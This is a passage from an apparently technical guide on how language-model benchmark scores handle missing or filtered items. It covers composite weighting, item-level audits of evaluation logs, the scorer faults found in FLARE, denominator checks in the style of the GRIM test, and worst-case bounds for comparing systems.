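Language tasks therefore carry 78% of the weight in the total. Giving the two groups equal weight would cut that to 50%, and either scheme could accurately be called an equal-weight average. Even at 22%, the human-behaviour scores affect the ranking, because the model with the best language-task average in the paper's comparison (53.59) does not have the best overall score.

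Splitting a task has a similar effect. Kearns (2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*) collected results for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from a public leaderboard's raw files. The files list two of the tasks as three separate tasks each, one per level of complexity. Averaging the listed tasks equally would have given each of those two tasks three times the weight of any other. Kearns recombined the levels before the analysis.

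### Composite scores with missing results

A composite score averages the results of several benchmarks. A model may lack one of them because the benchmark is expensive to run, the model can't process its input, or the developer chose not to report it. The usual way round this is to skip the missing result and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to one:

**composite = sum of (weight × score) over available benchmarks / sum of their weights**

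Skipping a result sounds neutral, but it gives exactly the same composite as filling the gap with the model's own average on the other benchmarks. If the missing benchmark is unusually hard, that is generous. An invented case with equal weights shows how generous:

| | Coding | Science | Hard mathematics | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 21 | 57 |
| Model B | 76 | 64 | no result | 70 |

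Model B leads by 13 points even though it scores lower than Model A on both benchmarks they share. The formula has the same effect as giving Model B a score of 70 in mathematics. To lead with mathematics counted, Model B would need to score above 31 there, which is ten points higher than Model A's score.

Counting the missing result as zero would lower Model B's score to 47. That is reasonable if the evaluator ran the benchmark and the model returned nothing, but not if nobody ran it.

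#### Leaving out one benchmark for everyone

In a well-known early case, WNLI was left out of every model's score on GLUE, which combined nine language-understanding tasks. WNLI tested whether a model could work out what a pronoun refers to, but its construction was flawed. Always choosing the more common answer scored 65.1%, higher than every trained system submitted up to that point.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019) left WNLI out of the average in the main results table of *BERT*, the paper that introduced an influential language model, and said so in the caption. The larger version of BERT averaged 82.1 without it. For the official leaderboard, the team submitted the more common answer for every WNLI item, which scored 65.1. Adding that score to the nine figures in the table would lower the average to 80.4, close to the official score of 80.5, which combines some of the tasks differently.

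Leaving out WNLI raised BERT's average but narrowed its lead over OpenAI's GPT, from 7.7 points on the official score to 7.0 in the paper's table. Devlin and colleagues said they excluded it to be fair to GPT, which had not used the same trick. The exclusion is easy to defend because they stated their reason publicly and applied the rule to every model in the table, and the official score was also available.

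*Yuvion LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for content moderation, similarly prints two averages side by side. One covers all the risk categories in the paper's own robustness test, and the other, marked with an asterisk, leaves out "Spam & Flooding". Readers can see how the exclusion changes each model's average.

#### Different gaps for different models

Models are harder to compare when they are missing different results. *SlopBench* (2026), for example, ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is across several kinds of text. It averages the available outputs and does not penalise missing ones. Only 232 outputs (1.15%) are missing, but they all come from three models and are concentrated in particular kinds of text.

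GPT-5.6 Luna is missing 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs (29%), including every output for six of the 27 chat scenarios. Muse Spark 1.1 is missing all outputs for five essay scenarios. If those scenarios tend to elicit more repetitive writing than the rest, leaving them out improves both models' scores.

The paper tests this by ranking the models again on only the scenarios that all 18 completed. The top and bottom of the ranking stay the same, and seven models in the middle change places, each within the published uncertainty range for its rank. The gaps therefore had little effect on the ranking here. This is a good test because every model faces the same scenarios, but it discards usable results from the 15 models that had no gaps.

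Researchers sometimes drop models instead of tests. In the same leaderboard data, Kearns found that 181 of 4,576 models lacked complete results. The gaps showed no relationship to model size, publication date or overall performance, so Kearns removed those models and analysed the other 4,395. Dropping models works for a study of how benchmarks relate to one another, but a leaderboard can't drop a model that readers want to see ranked.

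#### Ranking models despite the gaps

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that keeps every model and uses ranks instead of raw scores. For each benchmark, the method averages each model's position across all complete rankings that agree with the known results. Suppose A beats B on a benchmark that C wasn't tested on. The possible orders are C-A-B, A-C-B and A-B-C, so the average positions are 1.33 for A, 2 for C and 2.67 for B. The method then combines these averages across benchmarks.

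Under this rule, a model gains nothing by skipping a benchmark just because it is hard, since a low raw score there hurts no more than a low rank on any other benchmark. But a model that would have come last still gains by skipping, because the method places it in the middle of the ranking. The method also treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 30 points.

Other methods predict the missing scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) arranges published results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then estimates the empty cells from patterns in the filled ones. If models with coding and science scores like Model B's usually do poorly in hard mathematics, Model B's predicted mathematics score will be low, instead of the 70 that rescaling implies.

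Scores are available much more often for popular models on popular benchmarks than for other combinations, but the standard mathematical guarantees for filling in missing scores assume that the gaps are random. The scores also come from different harnesses, which can shift a result on the same benchmark by more than five points. The paper therefore aims to predict a model's approximate score rather than its exact score.

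The predictions are also hard to check. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests MatrixFormer by hiding known scores and measuring how closely it recovers them. This test only works for benchmarks that someone ran. If developers tend to leave out results that would embarrass them, the unpublished scores will be lower than the published ones used for the test, and a method that passes could still overestimate models with missing scores. Predictions are useful for deciding which benchmark to run next, but a leaderboard that includes them in a composite should mark them as predictions and also rank the models on the benchmarks they all completed.

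## How to audit the scored set from item-level records

An auditor who has a record of what happened to each item can tell which items a score counts without rerunning the model. The audit has five steps and starts from the published benchmark, because a log doesn't show items that were dropped before logging.

In this invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 questions about a company's documents: 400 lookups, 300 calculations, 200 comparisons and 100 unanswerable questions. A model's reported score on it is 75.6%.

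### Step 1: Fix the dataset version and list its items

```
record sha256("benchmark.json")
published = load("benchmark.json")
for item in published:
    item.hash = sha256(item.question + item.answer)
stop if two items share an ID
print the number of items in each category
```

SHA-256 is a standard way to compute a hash, a short code that depends on a file's contents. Changing one character of the file gives a different code, so two people with the same code have the same file. If the files differ, comparing the hashes of individual items shows which questions and answers still match.

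Comparing item hashes reveals substitutions that a count would miss. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) introduce a shared format for evaluation results and use it to compare official results from HELM, a public harness, with their own reruns. On a task about matching product listings, both runs followed the same HELM recipe but had no items in common. Row order had changed in the software that prepared the data, so the recipe selected different examples.

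The file hash proves only which version the auditor has. To show that the evaluator used the same version, the auditor needs a hash or the question text from the evaluator's log.

### Step 2: Read the runner

The auditor next reads the evaluation script and its settings, looking for every place where an item can leave the calculation.

One such place is a category filter, like those in LoCoMo's runners. Searching the code for "filter" can mislead, because in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used harness from the research group EleutherAI, a filter cleans up a response before grading, for example by extracting the chosen letter. It removes no items, as the harness's *Concepts & Architecture* explains.

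Sampling limits are easy to leave on after a trial run. The first example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Quickstart* sets `--limit 100`, which evaluates only 100 items, and the printed results table has no column for the item count. The guide's sample table shows an accuracy of 0.2891. Accuracy over 100 items can have at most two decimal places, so the table must come from a different run, but it has no label indicating this.

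The source code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points* shows a second way to restrict a run, a setting called `samples` that selects items by number. The code that records the run's settings copies `limit` into the results but not `samples`, so an auditor should count the logged items even if the recorded limit is empty.

Skipped cases are harder to search for. Typical signs are a loop over stored responses instead of published items, an error handler that moves on to the next item, and an average that ignores missing values. Code that supplies a default answer when it finds none is also worth checking, because it keeps the item in the denominator but hides the failure.

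The last step is to identify the averaging rule. Some results files include its name. For example, the sample output in NVIDIA's *Evaluation Output* stores the micro average under the key `micro`. In other harnesses, the auditor has to find the line of code that computes the average.

The auditor should also check that this is the code that ran. Inspect's log records the code's version in the `commit` field, and the `dirty` field shows whether the evaluator's copy had changes missing from that version. If it did, the public code may lack a filter that the evaluator used.

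In the example, the runner contains `skip_categories: ["unanswerable"]`, and its average divides by the number of verdicts.

### Step 3: Join the published list to the log

The auditor now gives every published item exactly one status:

```
for item in published:
    record = log.find(item.id)
    if item.category in skip_categories:  status = "filtered out"
    elif record is None:                  status = "not run"
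    elif record has a score:              status = "right" or "wrong"
    elif record has an error:             status = "errored"
    else:                                 status = "unscored"
```

for record in log:
    stop if record.id is not in published
```

The code checks for a score before an error because a harness such as Inspect may have graded an item despite a crash. If a benchmark gives partial credit, the auditor stores the credit instead of "right" or "wrong". If the model attempted each item several times, the auditor joins the records on both item ID and attempt number.

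These are the fields that make the join possible, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, lm-evaluation-harness' documentation and Batzner and colleagues:

| Purpose | Inspect | lm-evaluation-harness | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the item | `id`, `epoch` (attempt number) | `doc_hash`, `target_hash` | `sample_id`, `sample_hash` |
| See which items the run selected | `sample_ids`, `limit`, `sample_id` | `limit`, `n-samples` | row count of the item file |
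| Find failures and verdicts | `error`, `invalidation`, `scores` | metric values for each item | `score`, `is_correct` |
| Connect items to the headline | `scored_samples`, `unscored_samples`, `headline_metric` | `results` | `evaluation_result_id` |
| Check the version | `commit`, `dirty` | `git_hash` | checksum of the item file |

Two of Inspect's fields are easy to misread. `limit` in the run's settings is the maximum number of items, but `limit` in an item's record is the time, token or other limit that stopped that item. `total_samples` is the number of selected items multiplied by the number of attempts per item. A run of 900 items with four attempts each has a `total_samples` of 3,600, which does not show the 100 items that the task's code removed beforehand.

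#### Mistakes that hide missing items

The most damaging mistake is to keep only the items that appear in both lists. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) match saved results by question ID and keep only the IDs that all the files share. This suits their comparison of how models answer the same questions with and without an image. In an audit of the denominator, it would remove the items the auditor is looking for.

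Joining records by row position is risky too. NVIDIA's *Output Format and Structure* says its software uses the row number as the ID when a dataset has no ID column. If an evaluator removes one row near the top of the file, every later result lines up with the wrong question. Matching on the question text or its hash avoids this.

Missing scores can be miscounted as wrong answers. Inspect marks an unscored response with NaN ("not a number"), so a script that checks only whether `score == 1` will label the item wrong. Every Eval Ever's converter for lm-evaluation-harness also records a score of 0.0 and an incorrect answer when it finds no numeric result. An auditor should therefore work from the original log where possible.

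An audit can also mistakenly fill gaps in the models' answers with correct ones. Degtiarev and colleagues looked for questions where every model with a readable answer chose the same option but the answer key had a different one. An early version of their program found only 12 such questions because it copied answers from the key into the models' answers. After they fixed the bug, it found 134.

A response can be correctly marked wrong and still be the result of a technical fault. In the HELM comparison, the official records for one reasoning task contained only empty responses from the Pythia models, all scored zero. When Batzner and colleagues ran the same models, the models produced text and scored low but above zero. Reading a few dozen of the responses marked wrong is an easy way to catch such faults.

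### Step 4: Tabulate the statuses by category

In the example, the join gives this table:

| Category | Published | Filtered out | Not run | Errored | Unscored | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 320 | 80 |
| Calculation | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 210 | 90 |
| Comparison | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Unanswerable | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
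| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **0** | **0** | **80** | **620** | **200** |

The statuses in each row must add up to the published count. A mismatch means the join lost an item or counted one twice. Every row in the table adds up, and 820 of the 1,000 items received a verdict. Coverage is 100% for lookup and calculation, 60% for comparison and 0% for unanswerable questions.

The table also puts bounds on the full score. The score is 620 of 1,000 (62.0%) if the model would have failed all 180 missing items, and 800 of 1,000 (80.0%) if it would have got them all right. Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026), in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, trace this kind of worst-case range to the economist Charles Manski's work on missing data. The range requires no assumption about why the items are missing, and its width is always the uncovered share of the benchmark, here 18 percentage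 points.

The reported 75.6% is one of many values inside the range. It would be the score on the full set only if the model got 136 of the 180 missing items right.

The statuses also show how to narrow the range. The 80 comparison items may need only regrading, because the log should contain the model's responses. If a repaired grader marks 50 of them right, the range becomes 67.0% to 77.0%. The remaining ten-point gap comes from the unanswerable questions, and closing it requires running the model on them.

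### Step 5: Recompute the headline score

The last step is to find a calculation that reproduces the reported number. The counts in the table allow several:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Right answers / items with a verdict | 620 / 820 = 75.6% |
| Right answers / items run | 620 / 900 = 68.9% |
| Right answers / published items | 620 / 1,000 = 62.0% |
| Equal-weight average of the three scored categories | (80% + 70% + 75%) / 3 = 75.0% |

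Only the first one matches, and it agrees with the code read in step 2. The full explanation is that the runner drops the unanswerable questions and the average leaves out the 80 comparison items without a verdict.

The auditor should compute this sum from the item statuses instead of calling the harness's scoring function, which would reproduce the headline score along with any omission behind it.

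If no calculation matches the reported score, the auditor can check for a different dataset version, repeated attempts combined by another rule, or scores edited after the run. Inspect keeps the history of edited scores, and its `recompute_metrics` function updates the averages after an edit. A match may be a coincidence, since two formulas can agree to one decimal place. Comparing more decimals, or the category scores if the report includes them, usually tells the formulas apart.

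### Testing the scorer with known inputs

The status table doesn't show whether the scoring code's verdicts are correct. The auditor can test the code without running a model by feeding it responses whose correct scores are known in advance.

Suppose that "no" is the right answer to 150 of the lookup questions and to nothing else. The example's runner would then give these results:

| Responses | Correct score on all 1,000 items | Score from the example's runner | What the test can reveal | What it can miss |
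|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 100% | 100% | items that no response can pass | omitted items and wrong answer keys |
| Empty answers | 0% | 0% | credit for saying nothing | credit for meaningless text |
| "No" every time | 15.0% | 16.7% | a changed denominator, and how much a fixed answer earns | omissions that leave the share of "no" answers the same |
| A refusal every time | 10.0% | 0% | missing refusal questions | refusals in other wordings |

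A test that submits the answer key's own answers still gets a perfect score here, even though a tenth of the benchmark is missing, because dropping correctly answered items doesn't lower a perfect score. The test would have revealed LegalBench's impossible tax questions, but it can't detect errors in the answer key because the submitted answers come from that key.

Empty answers are more informative when mixed with perfect ones. If the auditor blanks every second answer in a perfect set, the score should be about 50%. A score of 100% means the scorer skips empty responses.

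The refusal test finds the category filter at once. An auditor should repeat it with several wordings.

Invented responses test the scoring code but not the evaluation run. They never time out or exceed a length limit, so they can't reveal items lost in those ways, and a grader may handle short, tidy answers but fail on a model's usual prose.

### An audit of published scores: FLARE

FLARE is a suite of financial tasks used in two benchmarks for language models, PIXIU and FinBen. Cao and colleagues examined its scoring code and compared published results with the score the code gives a model that never produces a usable answer.

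Their main case is a task called Headlines, which has 20,547 yes-or-no questions about financial news. The questions fall into nine types, such as whether a headline reports a rising price. The code removes spaces and line breaks from both ends of a response and counts it as "yes" only if exactly "Yes" remains. It counts everything else as "no".

A model that never produces exactly "Yes" therefore gets 68.06% accuracy, the same as a program that always answers "no". Both score 0.5995 on the leaderboard's measure, an average F1 calculated here from yes-or-no labels rather than word overlap. Another trivial program, which gives the most common answer for each question type, scores 0.7569.

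Cao and colleagues compared both floors with the scores released for 34 models:

- Nine scores are exactly 0.5995.
- Ten more appear only as 0.6, which is too rounded to tell.
- Four exceed 0.7569: FinMA-7B with 0.97, GPT-4 with 0.86, Gemini with 0.78 and ChatGPT with 0.77.

The nine identical scores are hard to explain any other way. A model that sometimes answers "Yes" could score 0.5995 only if it did so on almost exactly 42% of the questions, within a band 0.04% of the items wide. Cao and colleagues also ran five of the nine models themselves, and none ever produced an exact "Yes". In one case, a model wrote "Yes", some blank lines and "Yes" again, and the code recorded "no".

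For the other four models, including DeepSeek-V3, the only evidence is the published number. Without their original responses, the audit can't show whether they answered badly or merely in the wrong format.

FinMA-7B's leading score is also ambiguous. PIXIU trained the model on financial data built alongside the benchmark. That training may have taught it the subject, the required format or both.

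Counting items would not have revealed any of this, because all 20,547 items are in the denominator and coverage was 100% in every run by Cao and colleagues. But if a model never writes exactly "Yes", none of its responses affect the score.

#### Default answers and competing rules

Another FLARE task, German credit, has 200 questions about whether a loan applicant is a good risk. The code searches the response for the name of an option. If it finds none, it tries a list of synonyms, and if none of those match either, it records "good".

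None of the 200 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B named an option. The code found a synonym in one response and recorded the default answer, "good", for the other 199. The model scored 66.0%, the same as always answering "good". The software has a flag for missing answers, but the default prevents it from ever being set. Scoring a file of empty answers would have exposed the problem, because the result would have been 66% instead of zero.

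Based on the audit, it would also be useful to add two more known inputs. One is a response that repeats the question. If the question lists the options, FLARE finds an option in the repetition and grades it as the model's choice. Of the German credit responses in which the code found an option, 58.6% were such repetitions.

The other is a response that names two options. FLARE picks whichever comes first in the dataset's list of options, while lm-evaluation-harness picks whichever comes first in the response. On Financial PhraseBank, a test of sentiment in financial news, the same responses from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct score 39.0% under FLARE's rule and 81.1% under lm-evaluation-harness's. Always choosing the most common label scores 59.5%, so the model appears to beat that trivial strategy only under the second rule.

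Fixing the scorer is harder than finding the fault. On Headlines, Cao and colleagues cut each response at its first line break. Of five runs that previously had the "always no" score, two improved and three fell, one of them by 20 points.

The audit's comparison with published scores covers only Headlines. The team's own runs used open models with up to 14 billion parameters and allowed only short responses, so they don't show how often these faults affect larger models.

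### Changing one category at a time

A category filter can be hard to find in unfamiliar code, but its effect is easy to measure. The auditor starts with perfect answers and makes every answer in one category wrong:

```
base = perfect answers to all published items
for category in categories:
    changed = base, with every answer in category made wrong
    print(category, score(base) - score(changed))
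```

The replacements must be readable wrong answers, because empty ones would also test how the scorer treats missing responses. For an unanswerable question, the wrong response is an invented answer. The replacements must go into the response file before any filter or grader runs.

The size of each drop shows how much weight the category carries:

| Category | Every item counted | Unanswerable questions filtered out | All four categories weighted equally |
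|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 40.0 points | 44.4 points | 25.0 points |
| Calculation | 30.0 points | 33.3 points | 25.0 points |
| Comparison | 20.0 points | 22.2 points | 25.0 points |
| Unanswerable | 10.0 points | 0.0 points | 25.0 points |

If the headline score doesn't change, the category is not counted. If the score drops by the same amount for every category even though the categories differ in size, it is a macro average.

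This test would miss the example's 80 unscored comparison items, because the invented answers all receive verdicts. Repeating the test on the real log, by switching the recorded verdicts instead of the responses, gives a drop of 14.6 points for comparison (120 of 820), which reveals the loss. A single missing lookup item would change the lookup category's drop by only 0.06 points, too little to show in a rounded score.

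If the headline score is the minimum across categories, improving any category other than the weakest leaves it unchanged, even though the improved category counts. Starting from perfect answers avoids this, because making any category's answers wrong then lowers the minimum.

#### Checking what the questions can distinguish

In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea, which they call an identifiability audit, before any model runs. They list possible behaviours and check whether the planned questions would produce different results for those the evaluation is supposed to tell apart.

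The same check works on the invented benchmark. Two systems might both answer all 900 answerable questions correctly, while one declines the 100 unanswerable questions and the other makes up answers. With the filter on, both score 100%, and running more questions from the remaining categories would never separate them. With all 1,000 items counted, the first scores 100% and the second scores 90%.

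Luo and colleagues study logic problems whose answer is true, false or unknown. They want to know whether a model changes its answer when an edit to the problem changes the correct answer, and keeps it when an edit does not. An ideal model does this under both of two methods for reading its answer and for all six ways of assigning the three answers to the letters A, B and C. The audit compares this ideal behaviour with six flawed ones, such as never changing an answer or reacting to every edit:

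| Observations available | Flawed behaviours that look identical to the ideal one |
|---|---|
| The original problem only | 6 of 6 |
| Everything except edits that change the answer | 3 |
| Everything except edits that leave the answer unchanged | 1 |
| Everything except the second method of reading answers | 1 |
| Everything except the other letter assignments | 1 |
| Everything (36 observations per problem) | 0 |

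Accuracy on the original problems therefore can't distinguish the ideal behaviour from any of the six flawed ones. The full set of 36 observations can, though some pairs are enough.

In tests, two small language models got 62.0% of the original problems right but responded correctly to the edits only 32.4% of the time. Every response in this comparison was readable, so missing verdicts do not explain the gap.

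A clean result from such an audit depends on which behaviours are listed. Luo and colleagues note that adding behaviours could require more observations, and they tested the method only on artificial logic problems. The audit examines an evaluation's design, not its code, so it can't detect a runner that collects the right observations but leaves them out of the score.

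## What can be inferred when only the score is published

Most evaluators publish a score without item-level records, so outsiders can't trace what happened to each item. But they can still use the percentage to rule out some denominators and narrow the range of possible scores on the whole benchmark. Occasionally they can even tell which of two systems would score higher on it.

### Recovering the denominator

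If a grader marks every item right or wrong, a score on n items must be a whole number divided by n. Psychologists use the same fact to check published averages with the GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced in 2017. If 16 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 1/16, or 0.0625. An average of 7.06 is possible, because 113/16 = 7.0625, which rounds to 7.06, but no set of 16 ratings gives 7.10.

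Brown and Heathers start from a known sample size and test the average. For a benchmark, a reader can start from the score and test possible denominators. The reader multiplies the score by each candidate and checks whether the nearest whole numbers, divided by that candidate, round back to the published figure. Here are the results for two LoCoMo scores:

| Published score | Out of 1,540 (categories 1–4) | Out of 1,986 (all categories) |
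|---|---|---|
| 58.44%, the recomputed score for Zep | 900 gives 58.44% | 1,160 gives 58.41% and 1,161 gives 58.46% |
| 38.27%, CoMem | 589 gives 38.25% and 590 gives 38.31% | 760 gives 38.27% |

The first score fits only the four-category count, and the second fits only the full count. Three other LoCoMo denominators that evaluators have used fit neither score. *The Sleeping Agent* drops 51 questions about images or videos, which leaves 1,935, or 1,501 without category 5. The Memori paper uses 1,529.

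#### How often a wrong denominator fits

A percentage with two decimals can take about 10,000 values, and a test of n items can produce about n of them. A wrong denominator therefore has about an n/10,000 chance of fitting the published score, which is 15% for 1,540 items and 20% for 1,986. With 10,000 items or more, every percentage fits.

The test is therefore better at ruling out a denominator than at confirming one, and it needs a short list of candidates. About 100 of the numbers from 1,400 to 2,000 would fit a typical score.

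Several scores from the same evaluation identify the denominator much more reliably than a single score does. Liu and colleagues report scores for CoMem and five other methods on both 1,986 and 1,540 questions. All 12 scores fit their stated denominator, and ten of them don't fit the other one. The two exceptions are CoMem's 48.64%, which is 749 of 1,540 but also fits 966 of 1,986, and a score of 22.21% for a method called InfLLM, which is 441 of 1,986 but also fits 342 of 1,540. Someone who saw only CoMem's 48.64% could not tell which denominator it had, but the other five methods' scores on the same questions fit only 1,540.

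#### Testing category scores

The test is sharper for small categories, because a wrong match is less likely. For LoCoMo's 96-question category, the chance is only about 1%. *Scalaris* (2026), a paper on a memory system for business assistants, compares its category scores with those of Zep and another system, Hindsight. The fractions show which questions each score covers:

| Row in the comparison | Zep | Hindsight | Scalaris |
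|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 74.11% = 209/282 | 86.17% = 243/282 | 89.36% = 252/282 |
| Multi-hop | 66.04% = 212/321 | 70.83% = 68/96 | 90.34% = 290/321 |
| Open-domain | 67.71% = 65/96 | 95.12% = 800/841 | 93.10% = 783/841 |
| Temporal | 79.79% = 671/841 | 83.80% = 269/321 | 76.04% = 73/96 |

The "temporal" row contains three different categories. Scalaris appears to trail Hindsight in that row by almost eight points, but on the 321 questions that LoCoMo's code treats as temporal, it leads by 6.5 points (90.34% to 83.80%). A reader can find this mismatch from the printed percentages, without the systems' responses.

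#### What defeats the test

Averaging over several runs is the most common obstacle. An average of r runs of n questions has a denominator of r × n, so ten runs of 1,540 questions give 15,400, and every two-decimal percentage fits. Zep's corrected score of 75.14% fits neither 1,540 nor 1,986, but it may be an average, so the mismatch doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. The score of 58.44% matches 900 of 1,540, but Mem0's paper reports averages of ten runs per system. If this score is also an average, the match could be a coincidence and the test can't exclude 1,986.

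*ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) reports a score of 47.7% on 500 questions. A single run could not produce that score, because its score would have to be a multiple of 0.2%. Bering says the score is the average of three runs, which makes 1,500 attempts, and either 715 or 716 correct answers would round to 47.7%.

The test also fails when items can earn partial credit, because the total no longer has to be a whole number. It fails for macro averages too, because a macro average combines fractions with different denominators.

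Rounding a score to one decimal raises the chance that it fits a wrong item count, n, to about n/1,000. Half of all one-decimal scores fit a 500-item benchmark, and all of them fit a benchmark with 1,000 items or more.

The rounding rule affects which denominators fit a published score. The Scalaris paper gives its four-category score as 90.77%, but its category scores add up to 1,398 correct answers out of 1,540, or 90.779%, which rounds to 90.78%. The paper evidently cut off the extra digits, so a test that assumed normal rounding would have rejected the true denominator, 1,540.

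*mlscorecheck* (2023) presents software that handles some of these complications. The user enters the reported scores, their precision and a description of the experiment, and the program checks whether the experiment could have produced those scores. It allows a wider margin for truncated scores, which would accept 1,398 of 1,540 here but also accepts more wrong denominators. Averages over separate parts of a dataset are harder to check because there are too many combinations to test one by one.

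A consistency check is more powerful when several measures are reported. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) covers tasks with two possible labels, where all the usual measures are calculated from the same four counts (correct and incorrect answers for each label). These counts must add up to the size of the test set, so a wrong denominator that happens to fit the reported accuracy may not fit another measure.

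No such work is needed when the evaluator prints the fraction, as *MemStrata* (2026) does for another memory system: 1,205/1,540, or 78.25%.

### Bounding the full score

A reader who knows the denominator and the size of the published benchmark can calculate the lowest and highest possible full score. The limits come from setting the score on the omitted items to 0% and then to 100% in the omitted-share formula, where S is the score on the counted items and w is the omitted share:

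**lowest possible full score = (1 − w) × S**

**highest possible full score = (1 − w) × S + w**

Zep's 75.14% leaves out LoCoMo's category 5, so w, the share of items left out, is 22.5%. The lower bound on the full-benchmark score is 0.775 × 75.14, or about 58.3%, and adding 22.5 points gives an upper bound of about 80.7%. The formula also works for averages over several runs and for partial credit, as long as every item has equal weight and scores between zero and one point.

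As in the item-level audit, the range of possible scores on the full benchmark is as wide as the share of items omitted. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the range is only 3.2 percentage points.

Statisticians and economists call this approach partial identification: the data narrow an unknown quantity to a range instead of a single value. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) applies it to labels produced by language models, and cites a 1995 paper by Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski as a classical source on deriving bounds from faulty data.

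The extreme values may look too pessimistic or too generous to be useful, but real systems come close to both:

| System | Score on 1,540 items | Possible full score | Actual full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMem | 48.64% | 37.7% to 60.2% | 38.27% |
| Scalaris | 90.78% | 70.4% to 92.8% | 92.55% |

CoMem correctly declined almost none of the adversarial questions, while Scalaris got 98.65% of them right. Someone who assumed that each system did as well on the omitted questions as on the others would have overestimated CoMem's score by ten points and underestimated Scalaris's by nearly two.

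#### When a narrower range is justified

Random selection is the best reason to use a range narrower than the worst case. If an evaluator runs a random 500 items from a 5,000-item benchmark and reports 70%, the worst-case range for the full benchmark is 7% to 97%. That range is correct, but the ordinary margin of error, about four points either way, is a better guide because random selection makes the omitted items similar to the counted ones on average. This reasoning fails when the evaluator drops a whole category, because those items were not chosen at random.

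Results from similar systems are weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues tested several memory systems on category 5, using three language models and one grading prompt, and found success rates from about 7% to 45%. If Zep's own run fell in that range, its full score would be between 59.8% and 68.3%. The local version of Zep in that test scored 6.7% to 11.4%, which would narrow the full score to between 59.8% and 60.8%.

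The last estimate is stated too confidently. Zep's published score comes from a different setup, and a local version may not behave like the hosted product. The grading prompt was also strict, and rates near 90% or above have been reported for systems graded in other ways. The range based on all the systems is more defensible, but it also depends on the setup and grader being similar.

Measurements related to the missing results are a better way to narrow the bounds. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses imperfect predictions from a language model to narrow the bounds on an average when the chance that a result is missing may depend on the result itself. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, simple predictions cut the average width of the bounds by about 89%. That figure does not apply to benchmarks, where someone would first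 have to show that the predictions are related to a system's results on the omitted category.

### Why a confidence interval does not cover an omitted category

Zep gives its score as 75.14%, plus or minus 0.17. That margin probably describes how much the score varied between repeated runs, because it is far too small to cover even the uncertainty that comes from using only 1,540 questions. It therefore doesn't mean that the full score is almost certainly between 74.97% and 75.31%.

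If the questions are treated as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72.9% to 77.3%. This interval describes how the score might change with other questions from the same four categories. It doesn't cover category 5, because the sample has no questions from it. Adding questions to the first four categories would narrow the interval but provide no information about the fifth.

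| Source of uncertainty | Range for Zep's score |
|---|---|
| Probably variation between runs | 74.97% to 75.31% |
| Choice of questions within categories 1–4 | 72.9% to 77.3% |
| Unknown results on category 5 | 58.3% to 80.7% |

The first two ranges are for the four-category score, and the last is for the full score. Allowing for the choice of questions in the first four categories would widen the last range by only about 1.7 points at each end.

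Bering describes 43.3% to 52.1% as a "95% interval over the 500 questions". This is a good label because it makes clear which questions the interval is based on.

### Comparing systems scored on different items

The same bounds show when two published scores settle which system is better on the full benchmark. System A is certain to be ahead if its lowest possible full score is above System B's highest. When both evaluations omit the same share w, this requires:

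**score of A − score of B > w / (1 − w)**

When a LoCoMo score leaves out category 5, a system must lead by more than 446/1,540, or about 29 points, to be certain of leading on all 1,986 questions. Two systems that score 84% and 58% on the other four categories could therefore finish in the opposite order on the full set. Epoch AI's runs omit only 16 of 500 tasks, so a lead of 3.4 points guarantees a lead on all 500.

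A much smaller gap can be enough to rank two systems if one of them has a score for the full benchmark. Scalaris got 1,838 of the 1,986 LoCoMo questions right. Hindsight's published score covers only 1,540 questions, of which it got 1,380 right. Even if Hindsight answered all 446 omitted adversarial questions correctly, it would reach 1,826, or 91.9%, so Scalaris leads on the full benchmark. However, the lead could be as small as 12 questions, and a slightly different rule for grading refusals could remove it. The two systems also used different language models.

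The order is usually not settled, and comparing the headline scores directly can then give the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues compare CoMem with KV-Direct, a method that gives the model the full conversation:

| | CoMem | KV-Direct |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,986 questions | 38.27% | 34.59% |
| The 1,540 answerable questions | 48.64% | 43.83% |

CoMem leads on both sets. But if one paper had published only CoMem's 38.27% and another only KV-Direct's 43.83%, KV-Direct would have appeared to lead by 5.6 points. The bounds would have shown that this lead was uncertain, since KV-Direct's full score could be anywhere from 34.0% to 56.4%.

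It is better to compare the systems on items they both attempted, because neither then benefits from an easier set of questions and the result is more precise. On the 1,540 shared questions, Liu and colleagues put CoMem's lead at 4.81 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.34 to 7.34. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 1,540 similar questions, the interval would have been about 1.3 to 8.3. Pairing the results narrows the interval by removing much of the variation caused by differences in question difficulty.

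But questions about the same conversation are not fully independent. When Liu and colleagues resampled whole conversations instead of single questions, the interval widened to 1.27–8.32.

Category scores are enough to compare two systems on the same set of questions, though a paired comparison needs item-level results. A reader can exclude category 5 from Scalaris's total, which gives a score of 90.78%, and compare that with Hindsight's 89.61%. Scalaris's lead is 18 questions out of 1,540, too few to rank the two systems with confidence, and the comparison applies only to answerable questions.

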